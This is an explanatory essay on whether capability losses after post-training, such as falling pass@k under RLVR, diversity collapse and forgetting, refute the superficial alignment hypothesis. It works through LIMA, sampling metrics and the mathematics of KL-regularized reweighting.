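# Do capability losses after post-training refute the superficial alignment hypothesis?

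## The hypothesis, and the losses said to count against it

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and the later training that turns it into an assistant mostly settles how it responds. Researchers at Meta AI and three universities proposed the hypothesis in 2023. Other researchers have since found that after this later training, models solve fewer distinct problems over many attempts, give less varied answers, and miss some questions they used to get right. Whether these losses refute the hypothesis depends on exactly what it claims, and on what "loss" can mean for a system that answers by drawing at random from a probability distribution.

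"Alignment" here means any training that fits a model to its users and tasks, whether or not it involves human values. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) use "adapted" instead of "aligned" in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* to avoid confusion.

### Stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a vast collection of text and produces a base model, which continues documents rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models name George W. Bush. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, then runs on into Jeb Bush, executive orders and facts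 about the calendar for 2009, while the post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Post-training means all training after pretraining, and it usually has three parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference tuning uses judgments of which response is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on the pairs of responses. The newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a problem several times, an automatic checker such as a unit test marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more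 likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes the last two parts by what evaluates the responses, which is a learned model in preference tuning and a program in RLVR.

### The LIMA experiment

The superficial alignment hypothesis, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) state it in *LIMA*, is that pretraining gives a model "almost entirely" all of its knowledge and capabilities, and that alignment then shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it answers people. A subdistribution of formats is roughly one slice of the many kinds of text that a base model can produce, such as helpful answers rather than forum quarrels or lists of links.

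"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" argues that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens. They picked 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts ranged widely, but the responses kept to the tone of a helpful assistant. The researchers used no preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

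For the human comparison, the team collected one response to each of 300 test prompts from LIMA and from five other models. Crowd workers saw two responses at a time and picked the better one or called it a tie. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and in a smaller follow-up it lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten tests. Adding just 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to converse during pretraining and that limited supervision had only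 brought out this ability.

This is good evidence that a little fine-tuning has a large effect on tone and format, but weaker evidence about ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from LIMA, preferred the first copy's responses 84.4% of the time. Human judges might have been less likely to prefer wrong answers, but the result shows that a preference score can strongly favor a model that solves far fewer problems.

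The LIMA design has a bigger gap on the question of losses. The five models compared with LIMA did not include its base model, and each model gave only one response per prompt, so the comparison could not have detected an ability that fine-tuning had weakened. An appendix gives one hint of a loss. As training went on, LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose while the quality of its responses improved. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so LIMA was getting worse at predicting what people write on Stack Exchange.

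### Three claims under one name

The sentence from 2023 contains two claims, and readers have often added a third. The *origin claim* is that a model learns its abilities almost entirely in pretraining. The *selection claim* is that post-training picks among behaviors that the base model already has. The third, the *preservation claim*, is that post-training leaves the unselected abilities intact.

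The original sentence contains only the first two claims. It doesn't cover what happens to the formats that alignment doesn't teach the model to use. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't include preservation either when they broke the hypothesis into three claims of their own: that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, that post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task.

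Some paraphrases of the hypothesis add the idea that post-training leaves capabilities intact. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes it as the view that alignment mainly changes output style "rather than core capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe it as the view that post-training "merely surfaces" knowledge from pretraining. If post-training doesn't change core capabilities, the model shouldn't lose any, so a lost ability looks like a refutation.

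But one of these claims can be true while another is false. If post-training taught a model nothing new and destroyed half of what it knew, the origin claim would hold and the preservation claim would fail. If it added a substantial new skill without damaging the old ones, the preservation claim would hold and the origin claim would be in doubt, though the word "almost" allows some exceptions. A loss therefore counts directly against only the preservation claim. Using it against the other two requires a further argument, which is what the dispute is about. The dispute is harder to settle because the hypothesis is loosely worded. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definition, and they restate the hypothesis in terms of the length, in bits, of the program needed to get good performance out of a pretrained model.

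A separate difficulty is which training methods the hypothesis covers. In 2023 "alignment" meant instruction tuning (SFT on prompts and responses) and RLHF, the form of reinforcement learning then in use, and the LIMA experiment used only instruction tuning. Lambert's group introduced the name RLVR with the Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024. Lambert argues that the LIMA team wrote about style because academic post-training then focused on it, and that the hypothesis breaks down further as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing budget. By his figures, that share was small at first. DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on top of 2.8 million for pretraining, or about 5%.

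Lambert's position has changed as post-training has scaled up. An earlier Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, treats the success of reinforcement learning as the strongest support for the idea that post-training draws out what is latent in the base model. In the November 2026 edition of the book, he expects that idea to hold only for lighter post-training recipes. Many of the disputed losses come from RLVR runs, but the hypothesis was based on imitation training with a thousand examples. Citing those losses against the hypothesis, or using it to explain them, may be fair, but it extends the hypothesis to a very different kind of training.

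### What repeated sampling measures

One of these losses shows up only when a model gets many tries. Each answer is a random draw, so for any given problem the model has some probability *p* of answering correctly. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. The chance of *k* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has probability *p* = 0.01 of solving a hard problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is about 92%. If post-training lowers *p* to 0.0001, pass@256 drops to about 2.5%, and the problem goes from solved to unsolved on a benchmark. The model can still produce the correct answer, but it would need about 25,700 attempts to have a 92% chance of doing so.

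Researchers compute a benchmark's pass@k by averaging the pass@k of its problems (Todd Zhou, 2026, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*), so the score for one attempt and the score for many can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, which a base model solves with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01 on each attempt. The model's pass@1 is 15.5% and its pass@256 is about 96%. If training changes the two probabilities to 0.90 and 0.0001, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to about 51%.

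In practice, *p* has to be estimated. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain at least one correct sample. Putting the observed rate *c*/*n* into the first formula gives a biased estimate, and the bias matters most when successes are rare. With one correct sample out of 200, their method estimates pass@100 at 50%, while the first formula gives 39%.

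### When is a solution gone?

Strictly speaking, training never removes a solution, not even in the fall from 92% to 2.5%. A model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are never zero, so every answer of finite length keeps some positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. This also means that training never makes an impossible answer possible, since no finite answer was impossible to begin with. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomically large *k*, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution.

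So "removed" needs one of two qualifiers. One is a sampling budget, the number of samples *n* drawn per problem. A problem whose success probability *p* is far below 1/*n* will rarely show a success in *n* samples. Even after 256 straight failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 1.2%, which doesn't rule out the 0.01 in the example above. Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 samples per math problem, and that many straight failures would lower the bound to about 0.04%.

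The other qualifier is a decoding rule, the procedure that turns probabilities into text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains that sampling directly from a model's probabilities often produces unnatural, low-probability tokens. A common remedy is to exclude the least likely tokens. Nucleus sampling with a top-p of 0.95, for instance, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% and gives all others a probability of zero. If every correct solution to a problem needs, at some step, a token outside that set, no number of samples will find one. A low temperature also makes unlikely tokens rarer, but does not exclude them. At a temperature of 0.6, a token that was 90 times less likely than the top token becomes about 1,800 times less likely.

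### The losses, and what to call them

The dispute involves three kinds of loss. First, post-trained models solve fewer problems when allowed a large number of attempts, *k*. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. Second, post-trained models give less varied answers to the same prompt, which is called diversity collapse. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this through 13 checkpoints of the open Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. Third, post-trained models no longer recall some facts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that models answered correctly before a stage of post-training and incorrectly after it. All three teams sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with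 a top-p of 0.95, so they measured these losses with the least likely tokens excluded.

None of these measurements shows whether the ability was suppressed or erased. It is *suppressed* if the model no longer produces it in ordinary use but someone can still recover it from the post-trained model's own weights by sampling more, prompting differently or changing the decoding rule. It is *erased* if the only way to get it back from those weights is to teach it again. Going back to a saved copy of the base model does not count as recovery. By this definition, the solution whose probability fell to 0.0001 is suppressed, although few users would make 25,700 attempts to see it.

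It is hard to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or still has it but fails to show it. Harmon and colleagues warn that their own measure of forgetting may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction, scoring what a model can do under ideal prompting separately from what it does by default. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a study of deliberate knowledge removal, describes another test, in which experimenters fine-tune the model a little on paragraphs about a concept, leaving out any direct answers to the test questions. If accuracy recovers, they infer that the earlier training suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because the paragraphs also teach the model about the concept.

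The *alignment tax* is the capability a model loses, relative to a stated starting point, because of alignment training. In their survey of earlier work, Harmon and colleagues list a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues that applies the term to forgetting under RLHF. Thede and colleagues measure changes from models that were already instruction-tuned, while Yue and colleagues start from base models in their math experiments, so a 5% loss in both studies would not be the same tax. The choice of metric can also determine whether a change counts as a gain or a loss. In the two-problem benchmark above, the same training run raises pass@1 by about 30 points and lowers pass@256 by about 45.

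## The view that losses refute the hypothesis

The losses suggest a simple argument against the superficial alignment hypothesis, with two premises and a conclusion:

- The *availability premise*: if post-training only selects formats, every ability of the base model should remain available from the post-trained model under some format.
- The *loss premise*: some of the base model's abilities are not available from the post-trained model under any format that researchers have tried.
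- The conclusion: post-training does more than select formats.

An ability that fails under every format researchers have tried might still appear under another, so the premise that the ability was lost gets stronger as they try more formats without finding it.

The argument from losses is a reconstruction from the findings of researchers who measured losses, usually for other reasons. The hypothesis's best-known critics argue from gains instead. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification" because accuracy kept rising as they added fine-tuning examples, long after improvements in style had leveled off at about 100 examples. Lambert, in the Interconnects essay, calls it wrong because reinforcement learning on some math problems can raise a base model's scores across a suite of reasoning tests. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably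 false*, disputes the prediction that a small set of examples is enough to tune a model.

Researchers who stress the losses tend to hold views closer to the hypothesis than its critics do. *AGPO* (2026), which proposes a new RLVR algorithm, comes close to stating the loss premise when it says that after RLVR a model "loses the capacity to generate correct paths for some problems". But it attributes RLVR's gains to correct paths that the base model already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides the research on RLVR into a camp that thinks it amplifies existing abilities and a camp that thinks it adds new ones, and lists falling pass@k among the evidence for amplification.

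### Problems that models stop solving after RLVR

The main evidence for the loss premise comes from Yue and colleagues, whose paper was a best-paper runner-up at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They tested whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

For math, they compared base models with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC23 and AIME24 (30 hard competition questions). The largest *k* was 128 for GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, 1,024 for AMC23 and AIME24, and either 128 or 1,024 for Olympiad, depending on the model. They also tested programming (LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+) and math problems with images (MathVista and MathVision). The starting models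 in those two areas had already had some post-training, so those comparisons show what RLVR removed from a post-trained model, not from a base model.

Most of the RLVR models came from an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each problem and gives each response a score, its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

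Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

At *k* = 1, the RLVR models did better than their base models, but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models with especially strong results on AIME24, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but were still overtaken.

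Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model 20, with four solved only by the starting model and one only by the RLVR model. These counts are small, and a problem that a model solves about once in 1,000 attempts can easily be solved in one run of 1,024 samples and missed in the next. If each of the four AIME24 problems that only one model solved had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four favoring the base model.

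The loss grew with more training, which is a better sign that training causes it. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition-math collection, and tested it on those problems, 821 others from Omni-MATH, and MATH500. All figures are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
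|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The fall in pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9% is a net loss of about 43 of the 821 test problems. Most of the loss came after the first 150 steps, which raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on when training stops, and pass@256 doesn't always fall. When the team compared six RLVR algorithms (GRPO, PPO, ReMax, RLOO, Reinforce++ and DAPO), three slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six slightly beat it on MATH500.

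Two checks make the losses harder to attribute to lucky guesses or differences in randomness. A model that gets many attempts at a math problem may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. RLVR also makes a model's output less random, so the researchers raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's. Its pass@*k* improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

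The study does not fully test the loss premise. It varied the number of samples and the temperature but gave both models the same prompt, so it tested only one format, while the premise is about many. Sampling alone also cannot show whether the RLVR model could still finish a lost solution if given the first step.

### Losses that survive a change of format

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on formats. It studies *in-context steerability*, a model's ability to use new information in the prompt to move away from its usual answers. A model needs this ability to predict how a particular person will answer a survey question, given that person's other answers. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the base models with one plain prompt format. They tested the instruction-tuned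 models with that format and two chat-style ones, and kept whichever worked best.

Even so, the instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. In the same test on eight benchmarks of general ability, they did worse in 2 of 24 comparisons and better in 8. So these models could still use examples in a prompt, but they were worse at following examples that conflicted with what they would otherwise predict. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a related loss. Post-trained models matched human behavior less closely than their base models did in almost every direct comparison, and changing the prompt format did not remove the effect.

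The loss premise predicts this, but three formats are not many, and some of the drops are small. The three instruction-tuned models were between 0.5 and 2.2 points less accurate than their base models at predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. An ability that gets slightly worse under every format tried is still available.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, produced a much more complete loss. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favor one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions with one answer for each side. At first the models could answer from either side when told to. As training went on, they lost this ability and could no longer identify which answer matched the opposing side. For Llama-3.1, success on both tasks fell to near zero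 on questions held out of training. The models mostly failed to recognize the right answer, and refusals explained only a small share of the failures. The effect appeared with RLHF, with DPO and with SFT, which is the kind of training the LIMA experiment used.

The same experiments show why one has to test several formats. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from two options could still argue for it in their own words, though more training weakened that ability too. A little fine-tuning on recognition questions brought both abilities back to over 90%. By the definitions used here, this recovery doesn't settle whether the abilities were suppressed or erased, because the recognition questions came with correct answers and so may have taught the distinction again. The training was also deliberately one-sided, and at least one of the models, GPT-4.1 mini, had been post-trained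 before the experiment began.

Together, these studies make it quite likely that post-training makes some abilities worse under every format researchers have tried, which is a weak version of the loss premise. The strong version, in which the ability is gone under every format, has much less support.

### Support for the hypothesis in the same curves

Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model", which is close to the origin claim. They did not present their results as a problem for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

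One reason is that the starting models, when given enough attempts, also solved nearly every problem that the RLVR models solved. Another is a perplexity test, in which the researchers took 16 responses from an RLVR model to each of two AIME24 problems and measured how well the base model predicted them. It predicted them about as well as the more typical of its own responses, so they were the kind of text it was already likely to write. Two problems are weak evidence for a general claim, but the result is consistent with the comparison of solved problems.

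Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model along the whole pass@*k* curve. The researchers took this to mean that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while RLVR works with what the base model already has.

Both sides can therefore cite the same pair of curves. At small *k*, the RLVR model is ahead, but the base model catches up with more attempts, so most of that lead consists of solutions the base model could already produce. This supports the origin and selection claims. At large *k*, the base model is ahead because it solves some problems that the RLVR model no longer solves within the same number of attempts, which counts against the preservation claim. Citing only the large-*k* result as a refutation omits the evidence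 in the same study that favors the hypothesis.

The evidence for the origin claim also has gaps. One LiveCodeBench problem counted against it, and a total can hide both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems become solvable during ordinary RLVR while others stop being solvable, so a model whose pass@256 falls may still have gained the ability to solve some problems.

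### Raising pass@256 with a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues raised pass@256 above the starting model's level by combining RLVR with a little help from a teacher model. This result may look like an answer to Yue and colleagues.

They began with a weakness of GRPO. If every response in a group is wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, the chance that a group of *G* independent responses contains both a success and a failure is

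1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*

If each response has probability *p* of being correct, a group of eight, the size Yue and colleagues used in their own training runs, has about a 7.7% chance of containing a correct response when *p* = 0.01 and a 0.08% chance when *p* = 0.0001. The model therefore learns least from the problems it is worst at.

The remedy has three steps, which the researchers ran three times for each model. They drew up to 256 samples for each training problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of those problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions. Finally, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

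They tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the starting model, and the curriculum raised it by 9.8. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, the base model scored 40.0%, ordinary RLVR 26.7% and the curriculum 52.2%. The effect of ordinary RLVR ranged from a drop of 18.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500 to a rise of 24.4 for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. At least three of the five starting models had already been post-trained, so not all of these comparisons are with base models.

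This is evidence about what post-training can add. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) call post-training *elicitation* if it makes a model more reliable at things it could already do within a practical budget of samples, and *creation* if it brings new things within reach, for example by adding information. Solutions written by a teacher are new information. If the curriculum's gains come from them, the study challenges the origin claim, or at least the word "almost" in it. But a method that adds solutions cannot show whether losing other solutions refutes the hypothesis.

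The models also lost some solutions after the curriculum. Across the five models, Cai and colleagues counted 538 cases in which the starting model failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts, and 350 after the curriculum. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538, which leaves 312. The other 38 of the 350 must be problems that the starting models had solved and the trained models did not. That number is approximate, because some of the counts don't match the paper's own percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, not 86. Among the training problems, which the researchers tracked for three models, 142 became solvable and 24 stopped being solvable. Some of these changes are probably sampling noise. But the gains don't affect whether losing solutions refutes the hypothesis. If it does, these losses refute it even though pass@256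 rose.

### Whether selection implies availability

The conclusion also depends on the availability premise, where the argument is much weaker. That premise holds only if the abilities that post-training does not select stay intact. This is the preservation claim, which is not part of the original hypothesis.

A defender of the hypothesis need not claim that post-training preserves a model's abilities. They can accept that Qwen2.5-7B stopped solving four AIME24 problems after RLVR and still hold that the model's remaining abilities came from pretraining and that RLVR selected among them. The definition proposed by Vergara-Browne and colleagues does not require preservation either. It concerns how easily someone can adapt a *pretrained* model to many tasks, so losses in a post-trained model could not make it false.

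A critic can repair the argument by taking the word "formats" literally. After RLVR, a model still writes out its reasoning step by step and ends with an answer, the same format in which its base model solved the four lost problems. If post-training changed only the format, it is hard to see why those solutions would disappear while the format stayed the same. This argument is better than the original and does not need the preservation claim. But it refutes only a narrow reading, in which post-training selects styles of writing and nothing else, and the gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found already count against that reading without any appeal to losses. The argument does not refute the broader selection claim, because a way of solving a particular problem is also a behavior that training can select or pass over.

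However, a defender who declines the preservation claim can no longer cite the hypothesis as a reason to expect that a post-trained model can still do everything its base model could.

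## The view that loss is what selection looks like

A defender of the hypothesis can also argue that selection should produce these losses. A model's probabilities for all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training that makes some responses more likely has to make others less likely. If post-training teaches a model to use only some of the responses it can write, the others should appear less often in a fixed number of samples.

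Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, call the reinforcement-learning version of this idea *sharpening*. They describe it as the leading explanation of RLVR. On this account, the base model can already solve the problems, and training makes its best solutions more likely.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues list, as part of the evidence for the hypothesis, that a well-designed prompt can adapt a pretrained model to a complex task without any training. A prompt also narrows what the model writes but leaves its weights unchanged, so narrower output doesn't have to mean that the model has lost abilities. Post-training does change the weights, however, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training preserves those abilities.

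The argument is also vague about which responses should become rarer. We can make it more precise by working out what a perfect selector would do, but the result helps the defender less than one might expect.

### Ideal selection as reweighting

RLHF, and some RLVR, rewards good answers while penalizing the model for moving away from a reference model, which here is the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

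J(π) = Σ π(*y*) R(*y*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

Here π₀(*y*) is the base model's probability of answer *y*, π(*y*) is the trained model's, R(*y*) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sums run over all possible answers. Now define a new distribution

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(R(*y*)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(*y*) exp(R(*y*)/β) over all answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R(*y*) = β log π\*(*y*) − β log π₀(*y*) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

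J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is π\*. Under π\*, each answer's probability is its base probability times exp(reward/β), renormalized.

In this pure form of the selection claim, training adds no answers and only changes the probabilities of those the base model could already give. However, the formula describes a perfect optimum, and it doesn't cover SFT, the training used for LIMA, because SFT has no reward to maximize.

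### A rare correct answer becomes more likely

Suppose a base model gives a common correct answer with probability 0.30, a rare correct answer with probability 0.001, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.2. Then exp(1/0.2) is about 148.4, and the ideal result is as follows.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward/β) | Probability after training |
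|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 0.300 | 1 | 44.52 | 0.981 |
| Rare correct answer | 0.001 | 1 | 0.148 | 0.0033 |
| All wrong answers | 0.699 | 0 | 0.699 | 0.015 |

The output becomes much less varied. The chance that two samples are both the common correct answer rises from 9% before training to 96% after it. So the formula predicts a kind of diversity collapse. Nearly all the lost variety here consists of wrong answers, so one could see the collapse as quality control.

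But the rare correct answer becomes more than three times as likely, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 256 samples rises from about 23% to 57%.

Under ideal selection by correctness, pass@*k* cannot fall for any problem, whatever the values of *k* and β. When every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one earns 0, training multiplies the probability of each correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z. Z is a weighted average of exp(1/β) and 1, so it can't exceed exp(1/β), and the factor is never below 1. With β = 0.2, if the base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, the trained model would solve it on 60%.

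The formula also applies to each prompt separately. Raising the probability of the right answer to one problem doesn't require lowering it for another, so the fact that probabilities must add up to one can't explain why a model stops solving some problems while getting better at others.

Yet Yue and colleagues found that RLVR-trained models solved fewer problems than their base models at large *k*. Ideal selection by correctness does not explain this, so the defender needs a further assumption. Some correct answers may earn more reward than others. Training may miss correct answers that are too rare to appear in its limited samples. Or training on one problem may worsen the answers to another, because the same weights produce both.

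### How small differences in reward become large ones

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, develop the explanation based on unequal rewards. Dividing the formula for one answer, *a*, by the formula for another, *b*, removes Z:

π\*(*a*) / π\*(*b*) = [π₀(*a*) / π₀(*b*)] × exp[(R(*a*) − R(*b*))/β]

If the rewards are equal, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities stays the same as in the base model. In the example, the common correct answer remains 300 times as likely as the rare one for every positive β. If the rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the difference. With β = 0.001, which the researchers describe as commonly used, an answer that earns 0.1 more than an alternative that was equally likely in the base model becomes exp(100) times as likely, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times.

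A modest difference in reward can therefore make a correct answer too rare to see in practice. Suppose the rare correct answer above earned 0.9 instead of 1. With β = 0.2, its probability would still double, to about 0.002. With β = 0.02, it would fall to about 0.00002, and the chance of seeing it in 256 samples would be about 0.6%. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse is a natural consequence of solving the reinforcement-learning problem correctly. That is close to what the defender wants, because reweighting alone can cause this kind of loss.

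*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The two results are compatible, because the proof rules out only a probability of exactly zero.

This explanation fits RLHF better than RLVR. A learned reward model will seldom give two good answers exactly the same score, whereas an automatic checker usually gives every correct answer a 1. Some RLVR runs also leave out the KL penalty (β = 0). Any model that is always correct then gets the maximum reward, whether it can produce one solution or a hundred, so maximizing the objective doesn't require losing the alternative solutions or keeping them.

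Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty matters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, and says the penalty counteracts this pressure but needs careful tuning. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) puts more weight on the type of penalty, and argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the usual one. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the type of KL penalty matters less than its strength, the rewards, and the base probabilities.

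One of their own experiments suggests that real training can lose correct answers even when all correct answers are rewarded equally. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and rewarded either number equally, as long as the model used the right format. In the ideal case their formula describes, the model would have kept the base model's balance between the two numbers. Instead, all but one of the ordinary training runs, across a range of β values, ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. That implies a few settled on 2, a reversal that the formula rules out when the rewards are equal.

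The team's remedy, MARA, raises a further problem for the defender. It gives rare good answers just enough extra reward to make them as likely as common ones. In the example above, the rare correct answer would get a reward of about 2.14 instead of 1, and both correct answers would end up with a probability of about 0.496. In the experiment with two numbers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. MARA also selects among answers that the model could already give, so whether selection discards good alternatives depends on the reward.

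### One set of weights for every problem

The reweighting formula treats every answer's probability as free to move independently. In a real network, the same weights produce all of them, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, call this *negative interference*. When a model takes a small training step on solution *y* to problem *x*, the effect on solution *y*′ to problem *x*′ is approximately

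change in log π(*y*′ | *x*′) ≈ η × A × K

where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage of solution *y*, as in GRPO. K measures how well the two solutions' gradients line up. A gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make a solution more likely. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, K is negative, and reinforcing one correct solution makes the other less likely. If they point the same way, discouraging a wrong solution can drag down a correct one that resembles it.

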